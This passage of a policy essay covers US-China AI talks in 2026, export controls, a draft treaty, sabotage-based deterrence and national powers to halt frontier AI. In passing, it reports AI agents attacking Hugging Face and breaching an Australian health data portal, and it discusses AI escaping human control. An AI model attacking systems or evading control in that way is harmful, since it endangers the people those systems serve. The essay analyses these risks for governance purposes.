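Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. Before the visit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi instead said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

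The American and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". Neither text mentions a limit on training, a delay to any release or a halt.

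The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. According to China's Commerce Ministry, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it, they held a first round during the September trade negotiations, and a second was due by the end of November. This means the dialogue's leaders are senior and meet often, but tariff disputes could disrupt it. The same negotiators extended a trade truce only until 10 January 2027.

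China has reasons to distrust American proposals for restraint. Chinese state media carried the criticism that Amodei's September plan was a club with rules written in advance. The criticism has some basis, since Amodei would approach authoritarian governments last and doesn't want China to take the lead. A Chinese official would be joining an arrangement designed by people who wanted China to stay behind, and a halt that froze the current order would keep it there.

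In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent did not propose a halt, but such exchanges could help prepare for one, because two governments that test models differently would argue about whether the conditions for a halt had been met.

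A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country is a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest September results might be close to the most the relationship could allow.

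Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the new understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major military action. Either country could keep the promise without slowing its training of AI models.

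The Shenzhen summit was separate from the second round of the AI dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date of that round as 27 November. Three days before that date, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggested that the two countries discuss developers' duties before they release a system. As far as the public record shows, neither government has announced that the meeting took place or what it produced. They might keep a routine exchange quiet, but they would probably have publicised an agreement to limit AI development.

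Trump's position shifted slightly during the autumn. After Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and VOA quotes him as opposing anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. These statements are compatible with shared tests and warnings, but hardly with a halt.

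### Whether restraint hands China the lead

There is a serious argument for America to keep racing. Its lead is a matter of months, and if AI greatly speeds up AI research, whoever is ahead when that happens may stay ahead for good. Courts, reporters and employees could see whether American companies had slowed down, but a Chinese laboratory could carry on in secret, and American inspectors have no right to enter it. Racing when China would have stopped would expose both countries to an unnecessary risk, but if the United States stopped alone, it might never recover its position. Someone who fears Chinese dominance more than an accident will find even a small chance of Chinese cheating too high.

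Bessent also told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is too strong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and VOA reports that Australia traced a breach of a government health data portal to another OpenAI agent. But a better model does help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so a long halt that let attackers catch up would weaken defence.

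Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute the case for racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other state. If both governments believe this, the one that is behind has a reason to attack before the other finishes. Racing also leaves less time to make sure anyone can control the system. And if the American project succeeded, a few people would hold enormous power, which could undermine the democracy the race was supposed to protect. They conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint to racing, which makes their problem one of trust, as in the earlier stag hunt example, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

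A numerical example shows how much depends on the size of these dangers. Suppose a state values winning at 100, mutual restraint at 60, losing at 10, and a war or a loss of control at 0. Assume also that each state has an even chance of winning if both race, and that the risks of war and loss of control are the same whether one state races or both do.

| Chance of war | Chance of losing control | Value of racing alone | How sure a state must be that its rival will wait |
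|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 64 | It races even if certain |
| 20% | 30% | 56 | 86% |
| 40% | 40% | 36 | 40% |

In the first row, Katzke and Futerman would be wrong, because a state gains more by racing while its rival waits than it does when both wait. In the second they would be right, but a government that was only 80% sure its rival would wait would still race. States could therefore be in a stag hunt and still race because they had no inspectors to confirm that the other side was waiting. Trump's remark that the winner wins everything resembles the paper's starting assumption, but he has given little sign that he thinks winning is dangerous. If Xi but not Trump believed the third row was accurate, Xi would have no reason to expect American restraint.

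A second reply is that the United States can lengthen its lead with export controls, which stop companies from selling the most advanced chips to China without a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the best chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. Chinese companies could also rent better chips in foreign data centres. A rule announced on 16 November was meant to prevent this. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

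Smugglers have evaded the controls. Prospect's *Jensen Huang* cites an Epoch AI estimate that up to a third of China's AI computing may depend on contraband American chips. In the earlier example, the best Chinese developer, moving at half speed, caught up 14 months into a halt. If stricter enforcement had deprived it of a third of its computing and slowed it in proportion, catching up would have taken 21 months. The added delay would probably be smaller, because distillation and published methods let a developer make progress with fewer chips. Stricter enforcement now also wouldn't recover the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

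Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls encourage China to build its own chips and that it would be better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American ones. Bessent is less alarmed. He says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, but that they are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls could protect a halt of a year or two, but would be much less useful for a halt lasting the many years Lifland wants. According to HeadTopics, Trump has also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

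Controls also make negotiation harder. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent therefore leads both the department that helped restrict China's chips and the American side of a dialogue meant to build trust. The controls might help if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections. Without such an offer, Chinese officials can reasonably see a proposed halt as another way to keep China behind.

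A third reply is that an AI that escapes control would harm both countries. A self-copying agent wouldn't stop at the border, and an attack that shut down Chinese hospitals could look deliberate, whichever company's agent had caused it. The two governments agreed on an incident channel because of this kind of shared danger. This is a strong argument for a joint halt but a much weaker one for stopping first, because the American government cannot remove the danger by itself. If it expects a Chinese developer to have the accident anyway, stopping American work reduces the risk only partly and gives up the lead.

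Together, the replies support a short American halt, used for negotiation, while the US still leads. None of them would justify a long halt while China continued at full speed.

### A treaty or a threat

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be at a monitored site. The parties would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. People could keep using existing models.

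The draft is far stricter than anything the companies have discussed. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as many operations as the draft allows, and that training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many. The limit has to be low because better methods would weaken it. If efficiency tripled each year, a permitted run would achieve as much after three years as a run 27 times larger does today. The ban on research is meant to slow these gains, but it would be the hardest part to enforce because a new idea may fit in a few pages of notes.

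Enforcing the limit on clusters would probably require thorough inspections. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, 100 would need a little over nine months, and 10,000 would need less than three days. Inspectors could find 10,000 chips by their use of electricity, but 100 would fit in an ordinary office building. The parties would therefore have to track chips from the day they were made, including those smuggled into China and those China now makes itself.

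No government keeps such a register, and no inspectorate has the right to enter American and Chinese data centres. The methods inspectors would use against a determined state still need work. An American president would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, or would have to rely on an agreement that a successor could abandon. According to the draft, its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but the political will is missing.

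*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states could restrain each other through fear instead of trust. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would sabotage the attempt. It might start with spying and covert interference in a training run, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. If each state expected this, none would try. The authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, and argue that it already describes the position of the great powers. They also want governments to say clearly what would provoke an attack, and to put data centres far from cities.

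Deterrence requires neither a signed agreement nor agreed inspections, which is an advantage when governments can't even agree on what to call AI. But each state must be able to see what the other is doing. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a bid for superintelligence may be a company using its own unreleased model to do research. Without an agreed threshold for acting, a government might ignore a dangerous project or attack one that is developing an ordinary product.

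Sabotage also has to delay the rival long enough to matter. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. A developer whose training run fails can restart it from the last saved version, perhaps within days. To stop it for six months, an attacker would probably have to destroy chips or power stations, which the other side might treat as an act of war. The treaty's inspectors could at least look for another explanation before any missile strike.

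Wang now runs AI at Meta, whose data centres would be among the targets. On 22 November he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, VOA reports. Deterrence could delay a rival's superintelligence, but neither side would learn from it when building one was safe. The treaty would at least provide a place to decide that. Its draft also lets members act against a country that builds a dangerous system, so the two approaches overlap. A threat of sabotage might give reluctant states a reason to join the treaty, or a reason to hide their data centres.

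### Which governments could order a halt

A government has more control over what companies sell in its territory than over what they train elsewhere. Most legal powers now in force concern sales, as the table shows.

| Government | Power now in force | Proposed power | Effect on training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | None needed to block sales | Indirect, by closing its market |
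| China | Require assessment and filing before a public launch | None specified | Indirect, by closing its market |
| United States | Restrict chip exports; no general statute on halting frontier AI | Bills on testing, reporting and review | Direct but partial, by denying chips |
| United Kingdom | No power to block a model before release | Pause training, prohibit deployment, suspend services | Indirect, by closing its market |
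| Australia | No general power to halt frontier AI | A planned law | Indirect, by closing its market |

The European Union has the clearest power in force. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, companies that refuse have faced fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of sales. Losing its European customers would probably cost the company more than the fine.

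The AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission could therefore keep a new Claude model out of Europe, but it couldn't make Anthropic stop training it in the United States or using it for research there. The Commission may learn about a model before training ends, because a developer that plans to sell in Europe must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model's training will pass 10^25 operations.

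Chinese law has a similar gap. Rules in force since 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for AI services that could influence public opinion, but they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. The government hardly needs a statute to intervene, though. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the finance company linked to Alibaba, two days before its shares were due to trade. They could probably halt a training run as quickly, but it would be harder to convince Americans that the run had stopped.

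The United States has the most important developers, but it has no general law for stopping them. Even so, its government suspended two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, so a determined administration can hold back a release. A training run is harder to stop because the company is not yet offering a product.

Bills in Congress would add some powers, though the FRONTIER Act contains no duty to stop. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, goes further and forbids companies to deploy an advanced system unless they take part in federal testing. The penalty is at least $1 million a day, roughly half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this "can't wait until 2027". Congress almost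 certainly won't do either before then. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January, and a bill that Trump vetoed would need two-thirds of both houses to become law.

British regulators cannot test a model before its release or prevent that release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models only because developers let it. In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated law. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

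The trade committee wants a new regulator, separate from the Institute, that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* stresses that the safeguards would apply during development as well as after release. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the Institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. These are the most explicit powers to order a halt among the proposals here, but the committee can only recommend them. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several attempts by individual members to curb AI development. Such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

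The committee acknowledges that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London. A British regulator could order people there to stop, but Google could then move the work to California. Australia, which is planning its own law, has even less AI training to halt, so its powers would matter mainly for the models that people use there.

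Middle powers could still put some pressure on a foreign developer by barring from their markets any model it trained in breach of a halt. Losing one small market would make little difference, but a company that lost Europe, Britain and Australia together would have fewer customers to pay for the training run. A ban would not affect a military project with no customers, and it would be hard to apply to an open-weight model, which people could download anyway. The trade committee is looking for a wider solution and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure an international convention on AI safety.
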